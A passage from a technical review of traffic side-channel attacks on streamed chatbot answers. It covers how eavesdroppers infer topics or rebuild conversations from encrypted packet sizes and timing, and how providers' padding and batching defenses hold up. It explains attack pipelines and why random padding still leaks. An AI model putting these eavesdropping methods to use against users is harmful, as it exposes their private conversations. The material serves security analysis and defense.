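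Their own observations weaken the compatibility argument. Silicon Flow includes a token count in every event, where mainstream APIs leave that field empty, and vLLM adds a field for the model's reasoning, so software built for OpenAI's format evidently tolerates some variation. Any field that OpenAI itself adds also becomes part of the format everyone else copies. Compatibility is a more serious concern for a small vendor whose customers use strict or home-made clients.

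Optional fields can also make the leak worse. A customer can request the probability the model gave each token, which helps with debugging. Each event then repeats the token's text and lists its bytes as decimal numbers. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the list for " other" is [32,111,116,104,101,114]. The letters a, b and c have two-digit codes and the other lowercase letters have three-digit codes, so the event's length depends partly on which letters the token contains. A padding field sized for ordinary events could be too short to hide these differences.

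### Recovering whole conversations

*NetEcho* is named after an attack that tries to reconstruct both the question and the answer, rather than only identify the topic. The eavesdropper first sends the service thousands of questions and stores each conversation with its traffic. When the victim's traffic arrives, a retrieval model finds the stored conversations with the most similar traffic.

A language model on the eavesdropper's own computer then writes a similar answer, choosing only tokens that fit the recorded lengths. If the traffic shows tokens of 5 and 6 characters, "Hello" and " world" would fit. Where the traffic shows only the total length of a group of tokens, the program penalizes groups that add up to the wrong length. A second model, trained for reasoning, guesses the prompt from the reconstructed answer and the stored prompts. The eavesdropper sends these guesses to the real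 service, keeps the ones whose traffic best matches the victim's, and repeats the process for three rounds.

Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 95% over 1,200 conversations, for about $55 in API fees and 150 hours of computing on their own graphics cards. They counted a conversation as recovered if the guesses at the prompt and the answer averaged at least 50% similarity to the originals. That test was far too easy for medical conversations. All the medical prompts followed one template, so the prompts the retrieval model fetched had a cosine similarity of 0.943 to the victim's before reconstruction began. After three rounds against the GPT-4o API, the score was 0.937.

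The paper also reports 80% recovery of medical prompts, an average of three similarity measures. The fetched prompts averaged 0.80 on the same measures, so almost all of the apparent success came from finding a similar patient in the database. That could still harm someone's privacy, but it reveals much less than reading the question would.

The reconstructed answers are better evidence. One of the three measures compares texts letter by letter and gives identical texts a score of 1. On medical questions, the fetched answers averaged 0.320 before reconstruction. Reconstruction raised this to 0.474 when the eavesdropper watched the GPT-4o API and to 0.845 for the chatbot built on GPT. On legal questions, the scores were 0.416 before reconstruction, 0.493 for the API and 0.857 for the chatbot. Each score is based on 100 conversations, but the gaps are large and similar in both subjects. A defense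 that only pairs tokens made the wording of an answer much harder to recover, and re-streaming removed most of that benefit.

### One attack on 28 models

McDonald and Bar Or studied a narrower question across many more services. They collected conversations about money laundering by writing 100 versions of one question and putting each to a model up to 100 times. For the 11,716 other conversations, they used questions from Quora, a question-and-answer site, and asked each once. They added random extra spaces to make every query unique, so that a provider could not answer from a stored copy. Cloud computers recorded the length of each TLS record and the time before the next.

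The researchers trained three kinds of classifier, each on record sizes, on timing, and on both. They held back 20 of the 100 versions for testing, repeated each experiment five times with a different split, and took the median. Their main figure for each model is the best of these nine medians, which slightly overstates the attack's performance, though an eavesdropper would also choose whichever method worked best.

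The paper reports that 17 of the 28 models had an AUPRC above 98%, but its results for each model show 12 above 98%, one at exactly 98.0% and 17 above 97%. Seventeen is also the number of models with a projected precision of 100% at 20% recall, so the two counts may have been mixed up. Either way, the leak was common, affecting models from OpenAI, Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, among others.

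For most of these models, the attack's success came almost entirely from record sizes. Against Mistral Large, the most exposed model, the attack scored 100.0% using sizes alone and at most 64.3% using timing alone, where chance is about 50%. Randomness in the wording of answers gave little protection. Varying the temperature, a setting that controls how predictable a model's word choices are, had no statistically significant effect on the attack.

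In an extended test on GPT-4o, hosted by Microsoft's Azure cloud service, McDonald and Bar Or recorded 121,111 conversations and found that every type of classifier improved as its training set grew. An intelligence agency could gather far more data, so the figures for the 28 models may be lower than a patient eavesdropper could achieve.

The choice of topic, by contrast, probably made the classifier's task easier. Most of the 100 versions are ways of asking "Is money laundering illegal?", so the answers were probably very similar. The test versions were further paraphrases of the same question. The Quora questions covered subjects such as rainbows, coding bootcamps and job screening, and McDonald and Bar Or made no special effort to include closely related questions, such as ones about tax evasion. The experiment shows that a classifier can distinguish answers to a familiar question from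 answers on assorted other subjects. Finding every conversation about a subject as broad as political protest would be harder, and McDonald and Bar Or did not test it.

### Tokens per event and leakage

Some of the 28 services already sent several tokens in each event, so they can be compared with services that don't batch. McDonald and Bar Or estimated the number of tokens per event by assuming an average of 4.52 characters per token.

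| Model | Tokens per event | AUPRC | Projected precision at 5% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.0 | 100.0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini, from OpenAI | 1.0 | 98.6% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini, from Azure | 1.0 | 93.4% | 100% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 1.0 | 77.5% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 Plus | 4.4 | 99.1% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 91.2% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 | 84.0% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55.3 | 83.5% | 0.4% |

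Services that sent tokens in bigger batches tended to have lower scores, but there were large exceptions. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 Plus sent more than four tokens at a time and leaked as much as services that sent one. Amazon's Nova Pro sent about one token at a time and leaked less than Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent 55. Batching a few tokens therefore does not guarantee protection, and a service can resist this attack for reasons other than batching.

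The two Gemini models have almost the same AUPRC scores, but their projected precision is very different, at 100% and 0.4%. In a test of this size, a precision of 0.4% at 5% recall corresponds to roughly three false alarms, and 100% to none. That difference is too small to show that 55 tokens per event is safe and 18 is dangerous. McDonald and Bar Or also had only two-thirds of the usual amount of data for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which might have lowered its score.

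Comparisons between models cannot isolate the effect of batching, because models also differ in the length and style of their answers, their speed, and the equipment and networks they run on. The service matters even when the model and batching are about the same. GPT-4o-mini sent about one token per event from both OpenAI and Azure, but its AUPRC was five points lower from Azure. Azure did not reduce the leak for every model, since DeepSeek's R1 scored 99.9% there and 99.4% from DeepSeek itself.

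An average also doesn't show how much batch sizes vary. A service that always sends four tokens at a time and one that sends anywhere from one to eight could both average about four, but the varying sizes may leak information about the text, as they did at DeepSeek. To isolate the effect of batching, a researcher has to change the batch size while keeping the model and the service the same, as McDonald and Bar Or did in separate simulations.

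Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, attacks using timing alone scored 83.4%, nearly as much as those using both timing and size, while attacks using size alone scored 78.5%. Against Claude 3 Haiku, attacks scored about 80% with either signal and 91.2% with both. Padding the records of services like these would leave much of the leak in place, because the timing would still be visible.

### Measurements since the fixes

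McDonald and Bar Or collected all their baseline results before vendors deployed fixes in response to their warnings. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft made changes between August and October 2025, so the scores for their models describe services that no longer run the same way. Newer models have also replaced many of those tested.

The main check after a fix came from Microsoft. McDonald and Bar Or reported that they had directly verified Azure's defense and no longer considered the remaining risk practical. They wrote that OpenAI's defense also weakened the attack substantially and that Mistral's had a similar effect. Microsoft was judging its own product, but its researchers had also found the problem and published the attack code, so others can repeat the test.

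No outside group appears to have repeated either survey on live services. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) come closest in scale in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They recorded 60,000 conversations by sending 60 prompts 100 times each to ten openly available models. They then used a classifier to identify from packet sizes and timing which of six categories, such as mathematics or code generation, a prompt belonged to. Its average accuracy was 76.7%, compared with about 17% for guessing.

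Pouryousef and colleagues ran the models on their own server, so their traffic included none of the vendors' defenses. Their result confirms that undefended streaming still leaked information in 2026, with models newer than some in the earlier surveys. The test was coarse, with only ten prompts in each category. They also recorded traffic from teams of AI agents working on shared tasks, and identified which of ten types of task a team was doing with up to 90.7% accuracy. That traffic runs between an application's agents and the model, so padding the user-facing connection would not hide it.

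## What providers shipped, and why they chose it

Five companies changed their APIs between March 2024 and October 2025 to protect streamed answers. The four whose methods are public all added a padding field to each event, and none of them announced a change to event timing.

| Company | Date | Change to the API | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | March 2024 | "p" field | Simple, with no work for customers |
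| OpenAI | August 2025 | "obfuscation" field | To counter "certain side-channel attacks" |
| xAI | August 2025 | Not public | None public |
| Mistral | September 2025 | "p" field | None public |
| Microsoft | October 2025 | "obfuscation" field | To reduce the privacy risk to users |

### Cloudflare's quick fix

Weiss and colleagues reported the token-length attack to Cloudflare through its bug bounty program, which invites outsiders to report security flaws. They gave the company's engineers a notebook of test code and joined them on a call. Their paper suggested several defenses, and Cloudflare chose random padding, which it considered the simplest.

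One way to pad a token is to add spaces to the text itself. Cloudflare's service already wrapped each token in JSON, so the engineers put the padding in a separate field and left the text alone:

`data: {"response":" is","p":"abcdefghij"}`

In Cloudflare's seven sample events, the padding is between 2 and 37 characters long. A client that reads only the "response" field displays the same answer as before. Cloudflare said the main advantage was that neither its client library nor its customers' code had to change. It did not explain why it did not use batching or TLS record padding. It may have avoided batching because customers might have noticed a change in how answers appeared on screen.

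The fix also added little data. The padding in the samples averages 19 characters, and the field's name and punctuation take another 7, so a 500-token answer grows by about 13 kilobytes. Cloudflare had seen no malicious use of the attack when it made the change.

Cloudflare then extended the padding to AI Gateway, a proxy that developers can place between their applications and other companies' models. Customers of a provider that had no defense of its own could get padded streams by sending their traffic through the proxy. The padding starts at the proxy, so the connection between the provider and Cloudflare has only the protection the provider gives it.

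### When OpenAI started padding

*How hackers can read your chats with ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot*, an article by the security company Kaspersky about the 2024 attack, says that Cloudflare and OpenAI both added padding in response, and predicts that other developers will follow. The claim about OpenAI seems to conflict with both later accounts. Zhang and colleagues knew of no padded API except Cloudflare's in October 2025, and McDonald and Bar Or date OpenAI's fix to August 2025.

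The accounts mostly agree once ChatGPT and the API are treated separately. Zhang and colleagues agree that OpenAI padded the traffic of its web chatbot, which is probably what Kaspersky meant. OpenAI padded the API later. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providers had left their APIs unpadded because these already sent several tokens per packet, which made the known attack ineffective. This inference fits the low success rate that Weiss and colleagues had against OpenAI's API.

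For the API, the August date has better support. McDonald and Bar Or, who dealt with OpenAI during the disclosure, cite the update to its Python library that accompanied the new field. The update is titled "Adds gpt-5 and new api features", so OpenAI released the defense alongside a major new model, where outsiders could easily miss it. Padding also would not have appeared in the part of Zhang's data that came from the text of API responses.

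### OpenAI's optional field

According to OpenAI's Java library documentation, *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, the API adds random characters to an "obfuscation" field by default, which slightly increases the amount of data sent. Customers who trust the network between their application and OpenAI can set `include_obfuscation` to false to save bandwidth.

OpenAI says the padding is meant to "normalize payload sizes", which suggests making events equal in length, but McDonald and Bar Or describe it as random-length padding, like Cloudflare's. Two events that a developer posted in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, support OpenAI's wording. One contains "Yes" and 13 characters of padding, and the other contains a comma and 15, so both total 16 characters.

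If OpenAI pads every short token this way, it randomizes the padding's characters but not its length, so an eavesdropper would see events of one size, with no random variation to average out. Two events are too few to establish the rule, and they don't show what happens to a token longer than 16 characters. The developer who posted them also raised the problem of longer tokens, giving the example of a single token made of 100 hyphens.

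The same post reported that the padding covered text but not tool calls. It also said that customers could switch the padding off in Chat Completions, the older of OpenAI's two main APIs, but not in Responses, which added it to ordinary streams. OpenAI's Java documentation shows that Responses later gained this option. OpenAI has not said why, but another participant in the thread had asked for it and complained about how much bandwidth the streams used.

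Turning the field off saves at most 33 bytes per event, made up of 17 bytes for its name and punctuation plus up to 16 characters of padding. That comes to about 16 kilobytes for an answer of 500 events, or 16 gigabytes for a million such answers. An individual user would hardly notice the difference, but a company that processes answers in bulk inside a data center might reasonably turn the field off.

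The switch lets OpenAI's customer, who may not be the person at risk, decide whether to use padding. If the customer's application runs on its own server, turning the padding off makes no difference to an eavesdropper on the user's Wi-Fi, who sees only the connection between the user and that server. But if a program on the user's laptop calls OpenAI directly, the eavesdropper sees the API connection itself, and a developer who turns off the padding exposes the user without the user's knowledge.

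OpenAI's *Chat Completions streaming events* lists nine fields for each event, including its ID, the model's name and the text, but omits the "obfuscation" field. A client built to reject unlisted fields would therefore fail on padded events.

### Disclosure in 2025

McDonald and Bar Or began their research in January 2025 and started notifying providers in June. They delayed publication until November to give providers time to act. OpenAI and xAI had fixes within about two months, Mistral within three and Microsoft within four.

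Microsoft was the slowest of the four, although its own staff had found the problem and its security response center was coordinating the notifications. The company rated the risk as moderate. It did not say whether the rating caused the delay, but companies normally fix moderate flaws after more serious ones.

Microsoft may also have waited to see what OpenAI would do. Azure sells OpenAI's models through a very similar API, and Microsoft describes its own fix as mirroring OpenAI's field. Azure had lagged behind changes to OpenAI's format before. In *stream_options*, a discussion about the relay program One API, one participant noted that Azure's documentation lacked the `stream_options` setting, where OpenAI later put the padding switch. One API, which had treated the two services as fully compatible, would now need an adapter.

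Mistral gave its field the same one-letter name that Cloudflare uses, which saves 10 bytes per event compared with "obfuscation". McDonald and Bar Or report that xAI addressed the issue, but don't say how.

OpenAI does not name the research behind the fix in its documentation or in the option itself. In a podcast recorded with McDonald in December 2025, Bar Or said their work had led OpenAI and Mistral to add the new fields, but did not think the companies had said so publicly. The timing makes the connection plausible, particularly for OpenAI, which had left its API unpadded for more than a year after the first attack.

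Other providers declined to fix the problem, and several never replied despite repeated messages. McDonald and Bar Or do not name these providers or report their reasons. They write that they notified 28 providers, but their results cover 28 models from only 11 hosting companies, so they may have given the number of models by mistake. The four providers that shipped fixes could therefore be anywhere from a seventh to more than a third of those contacted.

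Particle News' *Microsoft details Whisper Leak that reveals AI chat topics* reports that, according to Microsoft's researchers, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud service, Google and DeepSeek had no fix. This is weak evidence because Particle is a news aggregator. A company without a fix might have been working on one rather than refusing to provide it.

Google and Amazon could have judged their exposure acceptable, since McDonald and Bar Or's attack had worked less well against their models than against most others. DeepSeek could not make that argument because its models were highly exposed.

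A model's maker cannot always fix the leak. McDonald and Bar Or thank Meta for its cooperation, but they tested its Llama models on servers run by Groq and Lambda. Only Groq and Lambda could pad the streamed events, because their servers generated them.

No further provider appears to have announced a fix in 2026. The recorded changes from that year repair or adjust software that relays streams between providers and their customers.

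### What breaks existing software

Small changes to OpenAI's format have caused failures in software built around it. Even the option to turn off the padding can cause a request to fail, because the option is a field in the request and some servers reject requests with unfamiliar fields.

async-openai, a library for programs written in the Rust language, works with OpenAI and with services that copy its API. Suppose a developer asks for a count of the tokens used and leaves the padding option unset. A library could send this:

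`{"include_usage":true,"include_obfuscation":null}`

The null value means no preference, but NVIDIA NIM, a system for hosting models, rejects unknown fields. Version 0.36.0 of async-openai therefore includes a test that the library omits the option when it is unset and sends only `{"include_usage":true}`.

New-api, an open-source relay that passes requests on to many providers, goes further. In February 2026 its developers wrote a change that removes the option from requests, even when a customer has set it, unless an administrator allows the option or the relay is set to forward requests unaltered.

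Neither program weakens OpenAI's defense by leaving out the option, because padding is on by default. If customers had to request padding, a relay that removed the option would also remove their protection. OpenAI has not given this as a reason for its choice, but it is a strong argument for padding by default.

Google ran into trouble with a field that clients do recognize. OpenAI's stream labels the speaker as "assistant" once, at the start of the answer, but Google's OpenAI-compatible service repeated the label in every event. In *OpenAI-compatible endpoint is producing corrupted response when streaming*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user complained that the repetition corrupted the output of clients built for OpenAI's format. A reply confirmed the fault and said it had been escalated. This probably happened because some clients join the values from successive events, which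 is right for the text but turns the label into "assistantassistant".

An extra event can cause more problems than an extra field. In May 2026 OpenRouter fixed a bug that made keep-alive messages crash OpenAI's client libraries. The error suggests that the libraries could not match the messages to any known event type. A dummy event with a newly invented type could cause the same failure.

These cases help explain why providers chose padding fields, although no provider has given them as its reason. A client usually ignores an unknown field inside a familiar event, but it may mishandle a repeated field or crash on an unfamiliar event. OpenAI, whose format is widely copied, also took on most of the risk for the companies that followed. Once clients had accepted its "obfuscation" field, Microsoft could use the same field with little risk of breaking them.

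### Did providers start batching for privacy?

Several providers were already sending tokens in groups, which also makes an attack harder. Zhang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's API grouped tokens as a simple countermeasure to the attack by Weiss and colleagues. That attack relied on the API sending exactly two tokens per packet, as it did in 2023, but by the time of Zhang's study the number varied.

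The change was slight, however. Nearly all of the GPT-4o packets in Zhang's recordings still held two tokens, so an eavesdropper who assumed two tokens per packet would rarely have been wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's motive is unclear, and suggest that the unusual packets could come from buffering or from how servers divide their time between requests.

McDonald and Bar Or thought that Google, Anthropic and Alibaba probably batched tokens to send fewer network messages or to redraw the user's screen less often. The timing gives this some support in Google's case. Ben-Gurion University announced the 2024 attack as one that affected every chatbot except Google's. Whatever protected Google's chatbot was therefore in place before the attack became public, so it is less likely to have been a deliberate response.

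The two explanations concern different companies, so both could be correct. But no provider has confirmed either, and the evidence for a deliberate defense at OpenAI is thin. The motive matters because a company that batches only for efficiency could switch to smaller batches if its customers wanted smoother text, without realizing that this would make their conversations easier to identify.

### Cost and delay

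McDonald called padding "extremely cheap" and expected it to have no effect on users. Bar Or said it costs money but is worth the price. The language model doesn't have to generate the random characters, so the provider pays mainly to send them. This is a small expense at 13 to 16 kilobytes per answer.

Batching sends less data than streaming single tokens, but it delays the first words. A model that writes 50 tokens a second finishes its first token after about 0.02 seconds and its tenth after 0.2 seconds, so sending ten tokens at a time adds about 0.18 seconds to the wait. After that, the screen updates five times a second.

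McDonald recommended sending tokens in batches of ten, with padding, and argued that models are now fast enough for users not to notice. Zhang and colleagues warn that large batches spoil the user experience, citing a 2024 complaint from an Azure customer that GPT-4o's text arrived in sudden chunks. The disagreement is partly about speed. A batch of ten takes 0.05 seconds to fill at 200 tokens a second, but a full second at 10 tokens a second. A provider with both fast and slow models would need to choose a batch size for each.

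Bar Or's preferred solution is to avoid streaming wherever users don't need it. Sherrod DeGrippo, the podcast's host and a director at Microsoft, called this "a hard sell" to product managers. Bar Or agreed about chatbots, but gave the example of software that indexes files and labels pictures in the background, where nobody is waiting to read the text. A developer can have such software request each answer in one piece, which hides individual token lengths without any change by the provider.

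## Experiments on padding

A server can pad every event to the same size, round each event's size up to a multiple of a block size, or add a random number of bytes. In experiments, constant padding has defeated attacks that rely on size, while random padding has only weakened them. Neither method hides the number of events in an answer or their timing, so protection also depends on how the model's server produces tokens.

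### Choosing the amount of padding

Suppose that one event carries " is" and another carries " Portuguese", which are 3 and 11 characters long.

| Method | Length of " is" | Length of " Portuguese" |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, to 40 characters | 40 | 40 |
| Block, to a multiple of 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Random, adding 0 to 35 | 3 to 38 | 11 to 46 |

Constant padding makes the two tokens look alike. Padding to blocks of eight characters reveals that only one of them is longer than eight characters. Random padding often hides the difference, but an eavesdropper choosing between these two tokens can identify " is" whenever the total length is below 11 characters, which happens in 8 of the 36 possible draws.

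A GPT-4o-mini answer from November 2025 gives more evidence that OpenAI uses padding to even out the length of its events, instead of adding a random amount. The token "author" came with five characters of padding, "J" with ten and " Tolkien" with three, so each token and its padding totalled 11 characters. All the other events containing text had the same total, counting the backslashes that JSON puts before quotation marks. The opening and closing events had different wrappers, and their lengths differed from the rest by multiples of 16 bytes. OpenAI therefore seems to round the length of the whole event up in 16-byte steps and fill the gap with random characters.

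If so, a 12-character token in that answer would have made its event 16 bytes longer. The cutoff depends on the wrapper, which includes the model's name. A longer name might leave room for only four characters, and an observer could then tell from an event's length whether its token was longer than four characters.

### Padding against speculative decoding

Wei and colleagues tested padding against their attack on speculative decoding, which identifies a user's question from a list of 50. They used three speculative decoding schemes. REST drafts text by looking up continuations in a store of old conversations, LADE reuses word sequences from the current answer, and BiLD has a smaller model write the draft. They trained the attack's classifier on 20 recordings of each question.

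Padding the text in every packet to 1,024 bytes cut the attack's accuracy to between 2% and 4%, compared with 2% for guessing. It also multiplied the payload by 230. The researchers chose such a large size because some recent systems can accept up to 128 tokens in one step.

In six of the nine tests with constant padding, accuracy was exactly 2%, the same as guessing one question every time. This suggests that the classifier did not use the number of packets, which constant padding leaves visible. An eavesdropper who counted packets might do a little better.

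For random padding, Wei and colleagues added between zero and a maximum number of bytes, with every amount equally likely. The table gives the attack's accuracy when the eavesdropper knew the exact wording of all 50 questions.

| Maximum padding | LADE | REST | BiLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 100% | 49.2% |
| 6 bytes | 25.6% | 90.4% | 26.8% |
| 12 bytes | 13.6% | 75.6% | 11.6% |
| 24 bytes | 8.4% | 48.0% | 5.2% |
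| 48 bytes | 3.6% | 27.2% | 4.8% |
| Payload growth at 48 bytes | 5.1 times | 8.2 times | 6.3 times |

REST was the hardest to protect, probably because its fixed store makes it produce nearly the same groups of tokens each time it answers a given question. On a second set of questions, all beginning "What are the symptoms of", the attack on REST was still 34.4% accurate with padding of up to 48 bytes. When users rephrased the questions, the same padding reduced accuracy from 40% to 8.4%.

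Wei and colleagues conclude that random padding offers a better trade-off than constant padding, but this depends heavily on their choice of 1,024 bytes as the constant. They did not test a smaller one. Padding to 1,024 bytes multiplied the payload by 230, so the average payload before padding was about 4.5 bytes. A server that never sends more than three tokens at once, each of at most 16 bytes, could pad to a constant 48 bytes. This would hide the size completely and multiply the payload by about 11, not far above the overhead of random padding for REST.

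One experiment padded each token instead of each packet. If every token takes up 16 bytes, groups of one, three and two tokens take up 16, 48 and 32 bytes, so the packet's length reveals exactly how many tokens it contains. At a low temperature, the attack still identified 40% to 50% of questions with LADE and about 80% with BiLD. A server that sends several tokens together should therefore add the padding after grouping them.

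### What counts as the cost

The 230-fold increase is an upper bound because it covers only the text of the tokens. Wei and colleagues left out the wrapper around them because its size varies between services. The wrapper is usually much larger than the token, so including it would make the increase much smaller.

An event from DeepSeek's API with a two-character token is about 266 bytes long, of which 264 are overhead. Padding it to 512 bytes adds 246. This makes the whole event 1.9 times as long, while the payload, counted as the token plus padding, grows from 2 bytes to 248, or 124 times. For an answer of 500 such events, traffic rises from 133,000 bytes to 256,000.

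On the same basis, padding the text to 1,024 bytes would make DeepSeek's traffic about 4.8 times as large and Cloudflare's about 12 times as large. Padding adds the same number of bytes to both, but the relative increase is greater for Cloudflare because its wrapper is smaller.

The absolute amount of added data is more useful to a provider. Padding 500 events to 512 bytes adds 123 kilobytes, about eight times as much as the padding fields that providers have adopted. At 50 tokens a second, this is an extra 12 kilobytes a second, which few users would notice. A million such answers would add 123 gigabytes.

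### Microsoft's live test

Most padding experiments simulate the defense, but McDonald and Bar Or also tested a deployed one. They collected traffic from GPT-4o-mini on Azure with and without Microsoft's new padding, and trained a classifier on sizes and timing to find conversations about money laundering. The classifier's AUPRC fell from 97.5% without padding to 92.9% with it.

If random guessing would score about 50%, as in the main survey, padding removed roughly a tenth of the attack's advantage over guessing. The padded score was still higher than the 91.3% that the same kind of classifier achieved on this model without padding in that survey. Scores from separately collected data are evidently hard to compare, so the drop within this test is better evidence of padding's effect than either score alone.

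McDonald and Bar Or used only one type of classifier here, LightGBM. In their extended test on GPT-4o, a classifier built on the language model BERT did better, so an eavesdropper might be able to exceed 92.9%. They attribute the remaining leak to timing and to the combined sizes of many events. If Azure rounds event sizes as OpenAI seems to, the combined size reveals little beyond the number of events, and timing probably matters more.

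They nevertheless judge that the attack "likely" no longer poses a practical risk with current techniques, and add that better methods could change this. Microsoft's public account omits "likely". A drop of less than five points seems a weak basis for either statement. But the judgment could still be right, because the AUPRC is a poor measure of how well an attack finds rare conversations.

### How rare false alarms would have to be

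Suppose that an eavesdropper watches *N* background conversations for every one on the target topic. If the classifier catches a share *r* of the targets and wrongly flags a share *f* of the background, then

precision = r / (r + N × f)

With 10,000 background conversations per target and a recall of 5%, 50% precision requires a false-positive rate of five in a million (0.05 ÷ 10,000).

McDonald and Bar Or's main tests were far too small to measure such a rate, because one false alarm in about 2,340 background conversations is already 427 in a million. Even with no false alarms, a test would need about 600,000 background conversations to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below five in a million.

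The paper doesn't give a precision estimate for padded traffic, and precision can't be inferred from the AUPRC, since the two Gemini models in the survey had similar AUPRCs but very different projected precision. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether Microsoft's padding raises the false alarm rate above what an eavesdropper could tolerate.

An eavesdropper can also watch the same person repeatedly, as McDonald and Bar Or point out. Suppose that one user in 10,000 has 20 conversations on the target topic, while everyone else has 20 on other subjects. The classifier flags 5% of the target conversations and one in 2,340 of the rest. An eavesdropper who acts on single flags would be right about 1% of the time. Waiting for two flags on the same person would catch 26% of the target users and be right about 43% of the time.

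That calculation assumes that false alarms are independent. An accountant who often asks about tax law might trigger several, so the true precision would probably be lower. The calculation still shows that a false-alarm rate that looks safe for one conversation may not protect someone who returns to a subject for weeks.

### Why random padding leaks

Random padding disguises a single token much better than a whole answer, because over many tokens the large and small amounts of padding mostly cancel out and an eavesdropper can subtract the average.

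The padding in Cloudflare's published samples amounts to a constant 2 characters plus a random 0 to 35. If all 36 amounts are equally likely, the average is 17.5 bytes, and the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is

√((36² − 1) / 12) ≈ 10.4 bytes

This is more than twice the length of an average token, so one event's size says little about its token. In an answer of 400 events, the random part of the padding adds up to about 7,000 bytes, but the uncertainty grows only with the square root of the number of events:

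10.4 × √400 ≈ 208 bytes

At 4.5 characters per token, the answer has about 1,800 characters. The eavesdropper can estimate that length to within about 12%, and can count the 400 events exactly because padding does not hide them.

An eavesdropper can also learn about the text from its average token length. Suppose an answer of 400 tokens uses either plain language, averaging four characters per token, or technical language, averaging five. The two versions differ in total length by 400 bytes. An eavesdropper who picks the version whose expected total is closer to the observed total would be right about five times in six, even though the padding on any single event is much larger than the one-character difference.

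A classifier can also add up sizes over shorter stretches, such as the first 100 events, where the uncertainty is 104 bytes. It can learn the usual pattern of a topic's answers by averaging many recordings, which leaves noise only in the victim's own traffic.

Equal-sized events avoid this problem, except where a long token needs a larger event, and they can also add less data. Padding every token to 16 characters adds about 11.5 characters on average, compared with 17.5 for random padding of 0 to 35 characters.

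### The same padding on different backends

If a server pads every token's event to the same size, an eavesdropper learns nothing from the sizes. But speculative decoding still makes the events arrive in bursts, and the eavesdropper can tell from the timing how many tokens are in each burst.

Zhang and colleagues report that simulated padding lowered their topic classifier's accuracy to what it achieved from group sizes alone. For GPT-4o, that was 10% to 11%, about the same as guessing among the ten topics. For a simulated chatbot running Qwen3-32B with speculative decoding, it was 78% on medical questions and 65% on legal ones. Padding that protects one service against this classifier can leave another badly exposed.

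The difference comes from how much the grouping depends on the text. When Zhang and colleagues asked DeepSeek the same question twice, the group sizes hardly changed, while GPT-4o's occasional bursts did not recur in the same places.

Zhang and colleagues give no separate accuracy figures for padded traffic and treat padding as though it removed all information about length, although random padding would leave some. A server that puts each group of tokens into one event and pads that event to a constant size also hides the number of tokens, if the events arrive at steady intervals. Wei's team tested constant padding on tokens grouped this way and brought its own attack close to chance. The two results are compatible because Zhang's simulated chatbot sent tokens in separate packets, so timing still revealed the groups.

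Wei and colleagues also measured how much timing alone revealed. They recorded encrypted traffic from a cloud server more than 1,500 miles away and tried to identify which of 50 questions had been asked. A classifier using the gaps between packets was right 14.4% of the time, and 6.4% when they simulated a busy server. A classifier using packet sizes was right 77.6% of the time.

The comparison makes timing look weaker than it is, because the size-based attack also used timing when it first combined packets that arrived within 55 milliseconds of each other. If every packet were padded to the same size, the combined sizes would still reveal the number of packets in each burst. An eavesdropper would probably use that count instead of the raw gaps between packets.

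GPT-4o's timing may still reveal information despite the near-chance result. The group sizes were only part of the timing information, and the data that Zhang and colleagues rebuilt from API text contained no real gaps. McDonald and Bar Or's classifiers, which used the actual times between records, reached an AUPRC of up to 83.0% on Azure's unpadded GPT-4o. Some of that success may come from answer length, because their timing data also reflected the number of events in each answer.

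Zhang and colleagues note that their GPT-4o result also conflicts with earlier work. Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) inferred private details from medical and financial conversations with 50% to 90% accuracy on ChatGPT, and 71% to 92% on a vLLM server. That attack used token sizes as well as signs of speculative decoding, so its accuracy does not measure what timing alone would reveal. Between the two studies, OpenAI may also have changed how it groups tokens.

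A provider can weaken its padding without changing the padding code. For example, turning on speculative decoding to make a model faster may create bursts that weren't there when the provider tested the defense. The provider would have to repeat the test after such a change, and test models separately if they run on different software.

### Whether compression shrinks the padding

Compression would largely undo the padding in Cloudflare's published samples. The padding is always the start of the same string, "abcdefghijklmnopqrstuvwxyz0123456789a". Once the longest version has appeared in the stream, a compressor such as gzip can replace every later copy with a short reference to it. Paddings of 10 and 35 characters would then compress to almost the same size, removing most of the random variation.

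OpenAI's padding uses random letters and digits, which compress much less. Each of the 62 possible characters carries about six bits of information but takes up eight, so compression can save only about a quarter. The answer's text is more predictable, especially when it repeats a name. If a stream contained " Tolkien" twice, compression could replace the second copy with a short reference but would shrink its padding much less. Two events of equal size before compression could then differ in size afterward, by an amount that depends on the text.

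The available captures suggest that providers were not compressing their streams. Cloudflare's packet sizes changed by exactly one byte for each character in the token, and DeepSeek's API added the same 264 bytes for every token. A compressor would have reduced the repeated wrapper to a few bytes and broken both patterns. McDonald and Bar Or leave compression out of their rule for the size of encrypted data.

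None of these experiments tested padding on a compressed stream. A provider, or a proxy in front of its servers, could add compression later to save bandwidth. To keep the padding effective, the provider would have to turn compression off for streamed answers or use TLS record padding instead.

### The length of the user's request

Padding the answer does not hide the length of the question. According to OpenAI's library documentation, the "obfuscation" field appears on the events of a streamed answer. The request containing the user's prompt does not have this field. An eavesdropper can easily distinguish a one-line question from a pasted contract, and may be able to recognise a standard form by its length.

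The request can also reveal the length of an earlier answer. Many programs that use a model's API resend the whole conversation with each new question, because the model needs the earlier messages as context. If the first request is 500 bytes and the second is 2,600, the extra 2,100 bytes contain the first answer, the new question and a little JSON. Since follow-up questions are usually short, this can give the eavesdropper a good estimate of the answer's length, however well the server padded the answer. A web chatbot that stores the conversation on its server avoids this leak on the user-facing connection, because the browser sends only the new question.

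## Experiments on batching, pacing and dummy events

Padding leaves the number of events and the gaps between them visible, but batching, dummy events and pacing can disguise them. In simulations, batching and dummy events have weakened attacks much more for some models than for others. Pacing can keep the gaps from revealing information, but an observer can still tell roughly how long the answer took.

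### Batching

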